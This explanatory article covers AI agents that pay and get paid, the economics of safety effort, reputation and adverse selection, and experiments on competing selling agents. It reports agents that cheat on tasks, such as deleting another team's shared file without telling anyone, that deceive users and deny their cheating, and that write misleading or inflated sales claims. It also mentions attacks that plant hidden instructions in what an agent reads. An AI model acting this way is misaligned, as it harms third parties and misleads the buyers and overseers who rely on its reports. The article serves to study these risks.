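# Market incentives and systemic risk when AI agents trade and pay on their own

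## What happens when an AI agent pays or is paid?

An AI agent is an AI system, usually one that runs on a language model, that plans and acts towards a goal without anyone approving each step. The person or firm it acts for is its principal. Since 2025 agents have been able to hold and spend money. They buy data, computing time and software services, and some also sell them to people or other agents. An agentic payment is one that an agent decides on and starts within limits its principal has set. The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026), an article in the German central bank's monthly report, likens those limits to the mandate a customer signs for a direct debit. They range from tight ones, where the user names the amount and the means of payment and the agent only submits the order, to loose ones, where the agent chooses the means and the moment and the user may take no part at all.

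Visa, which commissioned a study of the field with the data firm Artemis, distinguishes two kinds of transaction. In the first, an agent buys something for a person, such as a flight or a subscription renewal, for an amount typical of online shopping. In the second, a program pays another program, often well under a dollar, for a single answer from a database or a few seconds of computing. The second kind is newer, and its payments leave a public record.

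### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a small energy consultancy, the principal, asks a research agent to write a note on Spanish electricity prices. The consultancy has put twenty dollars in USDC into a digital wallet that the agent can use, with a limit of fifty cents per purchase. USDC is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer, Circle, promises to keep at one dollar. Partway through, the agent finds that it lacks hourly prices for 2025. A data vendor sells them as a file for five cents and has its own agent to answer requests and quote prices. The buyer and seller have never dealt with each other.

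The payment system is x402, an open standard that the crypto exchange Coinbase released in May 2025. It is named after one of the three-digit codes that web servers use to answer requests, such as 404 for a missing page. In 1997 the web's engineers reserved code 402 for "Payment Required", but it went unused for decades because fixed card fees meant that payments below a dollar weren't worth making. The purchase steps below come from Coinbase's documentation, and the message contents come from Cloudflare's developer guide, *x402*.

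1. The research agent searches an online catalogue of paid services, finds the vendor's listing and asks for the file with an ordinary web request.
2. The vendor's server answers with code 402 and a header that gives the price, the token and blockchain it accepts, and the address for the money.
3. The research agent judges the file worth five cents. Its wallet signs an authorization to move that sum to the vendor's address, and the agent repeats its request with the signature attached. No money has moved yet.
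4. The vendor's server passes the signature to a facilitator, a company (here Coinbase) that deals with the blockchain on the seller's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature and reports back.
5. The vendor's agent prepares the file.
6. The server asks the facilitator to settle. The facilitator submits the signed transfer to the blockchain and pays the network's fee, known as gas. Five cents leave the consultancy's wallet and reach the vendor's.
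7. The server sends the file, with a confirmation of payment.

Cloudflare notes that the facilitator checks and broadcasts a transfer the buyer has already signed, but never holds the money. More importantly, the payment becomes final before the research agent receives any data. Once the blockchain has recorded the transfer, the payment has reached settlement finality, the point after which nobody can reverse it. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of blockchain payments between agents, lists this loose coupling of payment and service among the field's main unsolved problems. Escrow and proof of delivery are attempts to solve it.

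Five cents is a realistic price for an agent to pay. The analysis firm Chainalysis found that 87% of x402 payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain, were for ten cents or less, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). Answers from language models were the largest category of purchase, followed by data and search services.

### Proving that the agent had permission

The vendor can tell from the signature in step 3 that whoever controls the wallet agreed to the transfer, but not whether the consultancy wanted electricity prices or anything else. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) addresses this gap with mandates, which are signed, machine-readable statements of what an agent may buy, from whom and up to what amount. Google announced AP2 in September 2025 and has since handed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login standards.

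Every purchase has two mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the seller, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the firms that handle it. According to the documentation for UCP, a related shopping standard, the first protects the business and the second protects the funds.

If a person is present, that person reviews the finished order and signs it. When the agent buys on its own, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* adds a stage. Someone at the consultancy first approves a set of constraints, such as electricity data for no more than fifty cents, on a screen that no language model may operate. This approval creates a pair of "open" mandates, which contain the research agent's public key so that no other agent can use them. They should expire as soon as the task allows. When the vendor quotes a price for its file, it signs a description of the order.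 The agent then creates a pair of "closed" mandates, tied to that exact description by a cryptographic fingerprint, and signs them with its own key. The vendor checks the order against the constraints, and the company that supplies the means of payment checks the amount. Both must run these checks in deterministic code, even if a language model handles the rest of their business, because the specification treats the agent itself as a potential attacker.

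Each check yields a signed receipt, and in a dispute the mandates and receipts together show what the user and each company saw. The specification doesn't cover how to decide the dispute or whether the goods are of adequate quality. A worthless file of "electricity data" at five cents satisfies every constraint the consultancy signed. (Older articles use the names from AP2's first version, Intent Mandates and Cart Mandates.) AP2 does not move money and works with several payment systems. Its developers publish sample code in which an agent pays with no human present, with one sample using a card and another using x402.

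Card networks build agent payments around the credential. According to Zhang and colleagues, Mastercard Agent Pay gives the agent a tokenized credential, a substitute for the card number that works only within the limits the cardholder has delegated. Visa's counterpart is Intelligent Commerce. According to Davidovic and Tourpe's (2026) note for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, both networks also register agents and give them cryptographic signatures so that a shop can tell a legitimate agent from a malicious bot. The consultancy's agent could sensibly use such a credential for a 400-dollar subscription, and the consultancy could still contest the charge through the card system.

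A card makes no sense for the five-cent file. Harvey's *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the crypto trading firm Keyrock, puts the fixed part of a card fee at about 30 cents and the cost of settling a stablecoin transfer at a hundredth of a cent. Each card purchase also needs its own authorization, which slows an agent that makes hundreds of them. The card and stablecoin industries are nevertheless converging. Visa and Mastercard are among the 40 members of the foundation that has run x402 since July 2026, and its parent organisation, the Linux Foundation (2026), says the standard will carry card payments as well as stablecoins.

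### Why the IMF note keeps the model away from the money

Davidovic and Tourpe divide this machinery into three layers. The first is intent, where the agent turns a goal into a proposal to buy a specific file from a specific vendor at a specific price. The second is authorization, where fixed rules determine whether the proposal is accepted. These rules include the fifty-cent ceiling, the mandate checks and screening against sanctions lists. The third is settlement, where a card network, bank system or blockchain carries out the accepted proposal without reinterpreting it.

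Davidovic and Tourpe separate the layers because of how language models work. A model samples each next word from a probability distribution, so the same request can produce a different purchase on a different day. This variation does little harm in the first layer, where it is part of what makes an agent useful for searching and comparing. But a payment system has to give the same result for the same instruction every time, and its settled payments are final. Davidovic and Tourpe worry about an adaptive system triggering irreversible payments with no fixed check in between. Making the model less random would not satisfy them, because that would not guarantee that anyone could reproduce or legally interpret a particular decision.

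Davidovic and Tourpe present the layers as a design principle, and existing systems fit it unevenly. x402 is hard to place because one short exchange includes the price quote, the authorization and the settlement. They discuss it under the first layer but list it under the second and third in their summary table. Hodge (2026), in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain investigation firm TRM Labs, observes that the agent signs the payment and the facilitator broadcasts it with no review in between, so there is no point at which to add a hold or a confirmation step. In the example, the spending limit that the consultancy set in its wallet makes up nearly all of the second layer.

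Even a strict second layer only establishes that a payment was allowed. Davidovic and Tourpe add that the separation shifts the risk from errors in single transactions towards the behaviour of the whole system, where many agents may each make a permitted payment at the same moment.

### How large the activity is

Press reports often put agentic payments at 73 million dollars across 176 million blockchain transactions. Both figures come from Harvey's report for Keyrock, a collaboration with Coinbase, Tempo and Virtuals, which have products in this market. They cover May 2025 to April 2026, according to Parameter and to ForkLog's *Keyrock Identifies Cryptocurrencies as Financial Base for AI Agents*. The totals imply an average of about 41 cents per payment, not the 31 cents that Parameter reports. The typical payment is much smaller, since Harvey's median is between one and ten cents and a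 minority of larger transfers raises the average.

Others have counted the same kind of payment. Visa's study with Artemis excluded transfers it identified as tests or wash trading, in which one party trades with itself to inflate volume. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined every x402 payment they could identify on Base. Hodge covered three blockchains.

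| Count | Period and scope | Payments | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey | May 2025 to April 2026 | 176 million | $73 million | 41 cents |
| Visa | May 2025 to 21 April 2026, tests and wash trades removed | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | 14 cents |
| Ling and colleagues | 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026, Base only | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 32 cents |
| Hodge | May 2025 to September 2026; Base, Solana and Polygon | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | 26 cents |

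Hodge's period is longer than Harvey's and contains more payments, but its total is 20 million dollars lower. The total depends heavily on what counts as an x402 payment, because blockchain records don't label them. When Ling and colleagues stopped requiring that a known facilitator had relayed the transfer, the number of payments rose by less than 3%, but their total value rose from 44 million to 772 million dollars. Bitquery, a blockchain data company, counted every payment of the x402 type on five blockchains in August 2026 and got 2.6 billion dollars. A single contract that moves money between blockchains accounted for almost nine tenths of that, and agents on Base and Polygon accounted for about 57,000 dollars.

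The usual signs of faked volume can't show how much of this activity is real trade, because an honest agent is also a bot that makes identical tiny payments around the clock. Ling and colleagues therefore checked whether the money ever reached someone outside the payer's own group of wallets. For 21.2% of the payments, it provably did not. Most of these came from three wallets that paid themselves 27 million times in November 2025 and all stopped within the same two seconds. A further 63.8% stayed inside a cluster of wallets with a common source of funds. In one cluster, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which sent 98% of the money back to the account that had funded them. Faking payments is cheap for whoever does it because the facilitator pays the gas fees. Reproducing all 136.7 million payments would cost the facilitators about $356,000.

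Genuine trade between independent parties therefore lies somewhere between 187,861 dollars, the amount that demonstrably reached sellers in the public catalogue, and 20.3 million dollars, the 46% of value on Base that was not provably manufactured. The true figure could be well above the minimum, because private services need not advertise and some of the internal transfers may be the bookkeeping of a platform with real customers. Keyrock's full report apparently includes a warning that the headline figure may overstate real commerce by as much as half, according to *Your Software Is About to Start Paying Its Own Bills*, a newsletter by bitfinance.

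Trade through x402 is not necessarily trade by agents, since a simple script on a timer can also pay this way. Hodge first removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left 25.6 million dollars. Of this, between 0.6% and 7.5% appeared to come from agents, or roughly 150,000 to 1.9 million dollars in well over a year. Hodge assumes that an agent pays varying prices and acknowledges that the test therefore misses any agent that buys one service over and over. Even if it missed most agents, the 73 million dollars would be a poor measure of what agents spend.

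The trend is also hard to interpret. Volume on x402 fell 93% in 2026, according to *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026), an article in the trade paper *American Banker*. Ling and colleagues found that the largest swings in their data came from operators switching their own campaigns on and off, so the fall may be as poor a guide to demand as the rise was. None of these counts includes purchases that agents make by card, which leave no public trace. In September 2026, the Bundesbank judged that agentic payments overall had only a small market share and were mostly at an early stage of development, which is consistent with the blockchain evidence.

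### The same purchase in economic terms

Small as the market is, the five-cent file already contains the problems that economists would look for in a large one.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a deal that falls on people who took no part in it. If the vendor's file includes meter readings taken from private homes without consent, the consultancy gets its data, the vendor gets its five cents, and the households lose privacy.

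Adverse selection occurs when good sellers leave a market because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones. A vendor who checks every price against the grid operator's records has higher costs than one who does not. If the two vendors' listings look alike to research agents, the agents will pay both the same, and the careful vendor will eventually stop selling.

Economists call something a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality, or whether it was necessary, even after receiving it. The research agent's data file may be one. The agent can open the file and count the rows, but it may be unable to tell whether someone measured the prices for a given night in March or a model made them up.

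Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads through a whole market, or hits all of it at once, rather than affecting only the parties to one deal. If Circle had to suspend USDC for a day, the consultancy's purchase would fail along with almost every other purchase on x402, because 98.6% of the payments in Harvey's count settled in USDC. The OECD's *AI Agents Conduct $73 Million in Autonomous Crypto Payments* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, lists this dependence as a potential risk and classes the matter as a hazard, meaning that harm is plausible but has not yet occurred.

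## When does competition reward safe agents, and when unsafe ones?

Neither the vendor nor the consultancy loses anything by ignoring the households whose meter readings ended up in the file. But if the prices were invented, the consultancy would publish a wrong note and buy from another vendor next time.

Buyers may well pay for safety that protects them, such as an agent keeping to its budget or ignoring instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. They have little reason to pay for an agent that protects third parties by leaving strangers' records alone or staying out of computers it has no permission to enter. This second kind of safety may even put a seller at a disadvantage, because an agent that won't take shortcuts that harm others tends to be slower or more expensive.

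### A small model of safety effort

The model below is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures.

A seller can put extra effort into making a job safe, at a cost of c. The effort spares the buyer an expected loss of h_b and spares third parties an expected loss of h_t. The buyer notices the effort with probability d, and the seller must decide whether to make it before knowing if this buyer will notice. A buyer who notices will pay up to h_b more for the job, while one who doesn't will pay no more than for careless work. On average the effort brings in d × h_b, so competition rewards it only if

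d × h_b > c

Society gains from it if

h_b + h_t > c

Only the second condition includes the harm to third parties. Suppose that c = 2, h_b = 5, h_t = 10 and d = 0.3. The effort costs the seller 2 but earns it only d × h_b = 1.5, so a seller that skips the effort can undercut a safer one and win the sale. The effort would have saved the buyer and third parties a combined d × (h_b + h_t) = 4.5, more than it cost.

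Making the seller pay for a tenth of the harm to third parties reverses the result. The effort then saves the seller another 1, bringing its total benefit to 2.5 against a cost of 2, so the safe seller wins. The break-even share is only a twentieth. A law that required full compensation but was enforced in one case in ten would have the same effect as making the seller pay a tenth every time, provided the seller could afford the full amount when caught. Better information would also reverse the result here, since the effort pays for itself once d rises above 0.4.

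Informing buyers is not enough when the effort costs more. With c = 6, society still gains 9, but even a buyer who notices everything will pay only 5 more. Competition will not reward the effort unless the seller has to pay for some of the harm to third parties.

In some markets h_b is negative, meaning the buyer is better off with the less restrained agent. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues give an example in *The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter on how agents may change markets. An agent that writes a tailored letter for every vacancy helps the applicant who uses it, but if every applicant has one, employers receive so many applications that they struggle to pick the right person. Applicants who could see which agents were more restrained would avoid them, so giving applicants that information would make the problem worse.

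The same chapter describes a way to charge agents for costs they impose on others. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, lets their owners charge agents for each page they fetch. Shahidi and colleagues call this Pigouvian, after the economist Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing an activity according to the harm it does to others. The charge works because a website can turn away an agent that doesn't pay, which the households with the electricity meters can't do.

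### What repeat custom can achieve

The model describes a single sale, but much of the case for competition depends on repeat sales. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked how far the prospect of future sales can keep a seller honest when no court enforces its promises and its managers place no value on honesty. They assumed that buyers know who each seller is, and that a buyer who gets poor quality tells all the others at no cost. A seller that cheats therefore loses all future sales of goods whose quality buyers can't check in advance.

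Under perfect competition, the threat of losing future sales isn't enough to keep sellers honest. Competition pushes the price down to the cost of production, so a seller expects no profit from future sales and loses nothing by forfeiting them. Buyers expect sellers to cheat, so they refuse to pay for anything above the minimum quality. Honest sellers survive only if the price stays far enough above cost that their future profits, discounted to the present, exceed the one-time gain from cheating.

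Klein and Leffler show that such a price exists under mild conditions. At an interest rate of 5% per period, it exists as long as a cheating firm expands its output by no more than twenty times its honest output. A factory could not exceed that limit, but a firm that sells software agents might, because it can copy them at almost no cost. Frequent purchases relax the limit by making the interest rate per period very small.

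How large the premium must be is the subject of Shapiro's *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983). A draft, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), sets out the derivation. A seller with a good name can cut quality once, collect the high price and leave the market. Alternatively, it can keep quality up and earn a smaller profit on every sale from then on. Keeping quality up pays at least as well if

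price = cost of good work + r × (cost of good work − cost of minimum work)

where r is the interest rate over the time between purchases. New sellers have to start at the price of minimum work until buyers trust them, and the later premium just repays that early loss. The premium rises if buyers purchase rarely, or if they are slow to find out what they got. It also rises if they sometimes never find out, and Shapiro gives safety features as an example. If buyers detect quality with probability d, r in the formula becomes r/d.

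With the model's figures and 5% interest between purchases, the formula implies that a careful seller must charge about 2.33 more than a careless one: 2 for the effort and 0.33 as the premium. The buyer saves 5, so the careful seller keeps the customer it lost in the single sale. This result strongly favours competition, and it should be stronger when agents buy the same service every day.

Reputation has three weak points. First, a seller that plans to vanish after a week has no future profits to lose, and Klein and Leffler assume that a disgraced firm can't restart under a new name, which an agent can easily do. Second, reputation rewards quality only after a delay. In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, Shapiro (1982) proves that when sellers choose their quality once and for all, it ends up below the level that fully informed buyers would get. Third, reputation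 still leaves out the harm to third parties, so with c = 6, even the most loyal customer would pay only 5 for the effort.

The argument also implies that fierce price competition can hurt quality, because it reduces the profit that makes a good reputation worth keeping. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, observed something like this in a simulated job market where agents built on language models spent each round either bidding for work or training. The agents undercut one another and trained less when the platform published the previous round's winning prices, and they trained more when it tied their pay to the quality of their work. The training improved the agents' skill, so it is only a guess, though a reasonable one, that safety would suffer in the same way.

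Buyers can punish a failure severely by switching to another seller. In *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026) had ten simulated users put factual questions to seven language models. After each answer, the user learned whether it was correct and adjusted its preferences. The most accurate model, Qwen3, ended up with 57.8% of the traffic, twice its 28.9% share of the benchmark scores. In another run it joined the market halfway through and got 36.0%, so its success depended on timing as well as accuracy. Because these users always learned whether an answer was correct, their case corresponds to d = 1 in the model. The consultancy with its file of electricity prices cannot always tell whether the data are correct.

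### Public tests of how agents behave

An outside test can raise d before a buyer has spent anything. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of how AI models behave on 17 safety benchmarks. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A buyer can now quickly look up this difference, even if it isn't apparent from a sales page.

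One of the scenarios shows why such a score may help third parties too. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. The user got the space, and the other team lost the file. A buyer who avoids that model for fear of being cheated also protects the other team. When the same trait of a model protects both buyers and third parties, competition for buyers will make third parties somewhat safer. It won't do so when an agent is honest with its user but willing to harm everyone else.

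Each variant of a scenario ran five times, and the 4.1% score for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can separate good models from terrible ones but can't reliably rank the good ones. The ranking also depends on the hazard. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, well behind the leaders, but two of them did best when attackers planted hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. These attacks succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon only 2.3% of the time, according to 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), a report on a Chinese financial news site. A buyer who mainly fears a hijacked wallet would therefore choose a different model from one who fears sloppy work.

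The tester has financial incentives too. Gray Swan funds its own public tests under a written conflict-of-interest policy but, as Faisal notes, it also sells private evaluations to the developers it ranks. It keeps the test items secret so that developers can't train on them, which partly addresses the worry about rigged benchmarks that Shahidi and colleagues expect buyers to have. A more basic problem is that Gray Swan tests models, whereas the consultancy buys from a vendor's agent, which combines a model with instructions and tools the vendor chooses. The vendor may not disclose which model it uses, and it can switch to a cheaper one overnight.

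Without measurements, buyers have few good ways to tell which agents are honest. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. According to the news site CyberScoop, the rate did not depend on how capable a model was, so buyers can't get a more honest agent by paying for the most capable model. Asking the agent doesn't help much either, because the models failed to acknowledge that they were cheating, and fewer than half said it was wrong when a user challenged them.

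Logs are more useful than the finished work for catching misconduct. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But no agent disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. So d can be high for a buyer who reads the logs even when it is low for one who sees only the finished work, but in a market the seller usually holds the logs.

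### How careful sellers lose

The economist George Akerlof set out the argument for adverse selection in 1970 with the example of used cars, but it also applies to data files. Suppose three vendors sell files that cost them 10, 20 and 30 cents to make, and a buyer values the files at 12, 24 and 36 cents, a fifth more than each cost. All three sales would benefit both sides.

If buyers can't tell the files apart, they will pay no more than the average value, 24 cents. The vendor of the best file would lose 6 cents on every sale, so it leaves. The average value of the remaining two files is 18 cents, which is less than the second vendor's cost, so that vendor leaves too. Only the worst file is still on sale. The good vendors leave without anyone cheating, because buyers judge each of them by the average.

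In the model of *Optimal Regulation in the Presence of Reputation Concerns* (2016), public signals of each producer's quality ease the lemons problem, because buyers then pay a producer according to its own reputation rather than the average quality of the market. Klein and Leffler, citing Akerlof, point out that when buyers can't trace a product to its maker, a seller that delivers poor quality loses only a small part of the future sales it destroys, and the rest of the loss falls on other sellers in the industry. For example, a consultancy that gets one bad file from an anonymous agent may well stop buying from any agent.

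Competition can also drive out a seller that wants to be careful, even when every buyer is paying attention. Under the first set of figures, two sellers might both make the safety effort and price their work at cost. If one drops the effort, it saves 2 per job, but buyers value its work only 1.5 less on average because they often fail to notice the difference. It can then cut its price by 1.75, win the customers and keep 0.25 on each job. The other seller must also drop the effort or close.

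Once both sellers have dropped the safety effort, they compete the price down to the new, lower cost, and neither earns more than it did at the start. Buyers pay 2 less per job but suffer 5 more in harm, and third parties suffer 10 more. Neither seller can afford to resume the effort alone, but a rule that bound both would raise their costs equally, so neither would lose customers. A seller can therefore sincerely ask for a safety rule that it does not follow voluntarily, although a large firm may also like a rule because small rivals can't afford to comply.

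In Shapiro's analysis, a minimum quality standard also makes good work cheaper. The higher the legal minimum, the less a seller can gain by letting its quality slip, so buyers pay a smaller premium to keep the seller honest. Buyers who would have been content with lower quality are worse off because they can no longer buy it.

### Whose interests does the buyer's agent serve?

So far we have treated the buyer as a single party that either notices safety or doesn't. In practice, the buyer often relies on an agent to notice it, and the agent's choices depend on who built it. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish between a "bowling-shoe" agent, which the marketplace lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes, and a "bring-your-own" agent, which the buyer controls and takes from one marketplace to another.

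A platform's own agent needs no setup and could be very good at spotting careless sellers, because it can draw on data that outsiders never see, such as return rates or complaints. But the platform may earn more from some sellers and can steer its agent towards them. The agent may also leave out better offers on rival platforms, and the customer has little chance of finding out. Shahidi and colleagues expect this risk to be greatest with specialised agents that a platform builds into its own service, though they also expect those agents to perform best there.

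An agent that the buyer brings can compare offers across marketplaces and has less reason to favour any of them. If many buyers used good ones, sellers would gain more from improving their work and less from advertising. This is one of the better arguments for expecting competition among agents to raise quality. However, such an agent has less information, because the platform decides what outsiders can see and may slow them down or shut them out. Most buyers will also get their agent from a company rather than build one, and Shahidi and colleagues think that such agents may end up free to use and paid for by advertising, as search engines are. An agent funded this way would have a reason to serve advertisers as well as the buyer.

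Even a perfectly loyal agent solves only part of the problem. It raises d and looks for sellers that protect its principal, but it has no more reason than its principal to care about the households with the electricity meters. If their data makes the file cheaper or better, a loyal agent will choose that file more reliably than a distracted human would.

Which kind of agent prevails will depend partly on who may enter a marketplace. In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, after allegations that it had accessed the site without permission, as LaMontagne reports in *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*. Shahidi told LaMontagne that either kind could win, and that firms and regulators are now making choices about access that will be "hard to reverse once defaults are set." Andrey Fradkin,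 one of Shahidi's co-authors, works for Amazon.

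## Do selling agents become less honest when they compete?

Selling agents could become less honest even if no one weighs the cost of careful work against what buyers will pay for it, as sellers do in theory. A vendor might train its agent on the pitches that sold best, or shut down unprofitable agents and copy profitable ones. An agent might also imitate rivals that are winning customers. Researchers have tested each of these processes in simulated markets. Dishonesty rose in several experiments, but how much it rose depended heavily on which model did the selling.

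### Training a model on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win customers. Each model wrote pitches for electronics from real Amazon product descriptions. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 customers with different biographies, who read two pitches for the same product, wrote down their thoughts and chose the pitch they preferred. El and Zou then trained the seller model on the pitch that most customers chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict what the customers wrote. They did the same with campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

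Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new products, candidates or articles, so a win rate of 50% would mean that training had achieved nothing. GPT-4o compared the messages with their sources and flagged misleading ones. These are the results for text feedback, which on average won slightly more often than the simpler method:

| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | Misleading messages before | Misleading messages after |
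|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Every trained model outperformed its untrained version, and in all but one instance, its messages also became more misleading. For example, the untrained model's pitch for a watch case left out the material. After training with text feedback, the model wrote that the case was soft, flexible silicone, a claim that isn't in the product description.

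El and Zou's abstract gives the increases in relative terms, which makes them sound much larger. The "188.6% more disinformation" on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The election figures come from different models.

The evidence is weakest for sales, the setting closest to an agent market. After training, Llama's misleading pitches rose from about 23 to about 27 out of 1,024. That increase could be noise in the checking, because GPT-4o's counts ranged from 18 to 26 when it checked the untrained model's pitches three times. Qwen misled more often after training but won almost no extra customers. With a second simulated audience, whose members had an age, income and education but no biography, misleading sales pitches increased again,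 while election disinformation did not change on average.

El and Zou asked people to compare product descriptions by the trained and untrained Llama, and people preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). This almost exactly matches the simulated result, so the gain in persuasiveness carries over to humans. But neither the simulated customers nor the human ones received the products, so they couldn't discover, for example, that a watch case wasn't silicone. In the earlier model, this means that d, the chance that a buyer notices, was close to zero. Real customers return goods and write bad reviews, and El and Zou acknowledge that training on real feedback might produce less fabrication. They also argue that simulated customers are a fair stand-in if the future buyer is itself a language model. This seems right for the moment of choice, but a buying agent can still inspect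 a file after paying for it.

El and Zou also compare the trained models only with untrained ones, so the experiment can't rule out that a model trained on randomly picked pitches might have drifted away from the facts too.

### Selecting the agents that cost least

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They studied selection, in which no model is trained and the market only decides which agents survive. In each market, 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task.

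Every agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, so an agent had to be right four times in five to break even. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents. In the control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random.

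Over 25 rounds, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the first market and fell from 37% to 10% in the second. In the control it rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs this could be chance. If the rewording did favour accuracy, the charge for tokens was strong enough to overcome that effect.

The instructions that survived show the cause. They included "Double-check your calculations" in the first market and "You are a silent calculator" in the second. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets long multiplications right mostly by writing out the steps, so an agent that wrote less was cheaper and more often wrong. In eight of the ten runs with a token charge, the whole final population descended from a single founding agent.

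No agent knew the payment rules or received any feedback, so none could have decided to cut corners. Pilgrim and colleagues measured accuracy rather than honesty, but a wrong sum does the same harm as a lie to a buyer who can't check it. The token charge resembles real conditions, because vendors pay for the computing their agents use. The first market's remedy requires someone to check every answer. The test was narrow because it used a single model doing arithmetic, and the agents never took customers from one another.

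### Ten real tools and an instruction to get selected

A vendor is most likely to use an off-the-shelf commercial model and ask it to bring in more business. *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens then, using real scrapers (programs that collect data from websites) from an online store called Apify. Ten tools competed to answer questions about Amazon products, and another ten competed on questions about Instagram accounts. All ten Amazon tools were described as sources of Amazon data, but they included review scrapers and a database of sellers' contact details.

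The researchers first tested what each tool could do. For each platform, they chose 30 targets, such as Amazon products, and 12 fields, such as price or bestseller rank, which made 360 questions. They ran every tool on every target and recorded which fields it returned. They call the resulting grid the capability matrix. It has one row per tool and one column per question, with a 1 where the tool returned the answer and a 0 where it didn't. This let them score any choice a buyer made without relying on anyone's description of the tools.

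On Amazon, the best tool answered 92% of the questions, the next best answered 83%, and four answered none. A buyer choosing at random would succeed 28% of the time, and one that always picked a working tool when there was one would succeed 98% of the time. For Instagram, the figures were 35% and 94%.

The buyers were two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. For each question they saw ten tool descriptions of up to 300 characters, in random order and under code names, and were told that all the tools cost the same. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The seller saw the vendor's original text, one real record of the tool's output, its rivals' current descriptions and how often buyers had picked each tool. Its instructions were to get selected more often in the next round, and they did not mention honesty or exaggeration. Tang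 and colleagues ran the market with five seller models, using the same model for all ten sellers in a market.

Tang and colleagues distinguish dishonest claims from inaccurate ones. Suppose a seller's sample record contains a title, a price and a rating. If the seller advertises stock levels, which aren't in the record, they count the claim as unsupported. If it advertises ratings, but the tool returns a rating for only 10 of the 30 products, the claim is inaccurate, though the seller had some reason to believe it. They call a field overclaimed when the tool returns it for fewer than half of the products. They measure honesty by counting unsupported claims. This measure is good but imperfect, since a tool may return a field for other products that is missing from the one record the seller saw.

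*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of competing merchant agents, measures fabrication by comparing added claims with everything that is true of the product. A merchant that correctly guesses a feature it was never shown has therefore fabricated nothing, though Tang and colleagues would count that guess as unsupported.

Sellers on all five models came to advertise more fields than the original vendors had, including fields their tools mostly failed to return. The researchers call this growth in claims toolflation. The table shows the Amazon markets in their last five rounds, with a range where results differed between the two buyers:

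| Who wrote the descriptions | Unsupported claims per description | Buyers' success | Best tool's share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original vendors | 0.5 | 87–89% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.5 | 91–92% | 70% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.5–0.7 | 83–93% | 49% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.6–0.7 | 89–94% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.6 | 87–90% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.1–4.9 | 29–31% | 11% |

With the first four models, buyers did about as well as before and often slightly better, because a list of specific fields helped them tell the tools apart. But the best tool usually lost customers, mostly to other tools that also worked. Individual buyers could differ widely from these averages. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the seller, the best tool ended with 90% of Claude Code's choices and 8% of Codex's.

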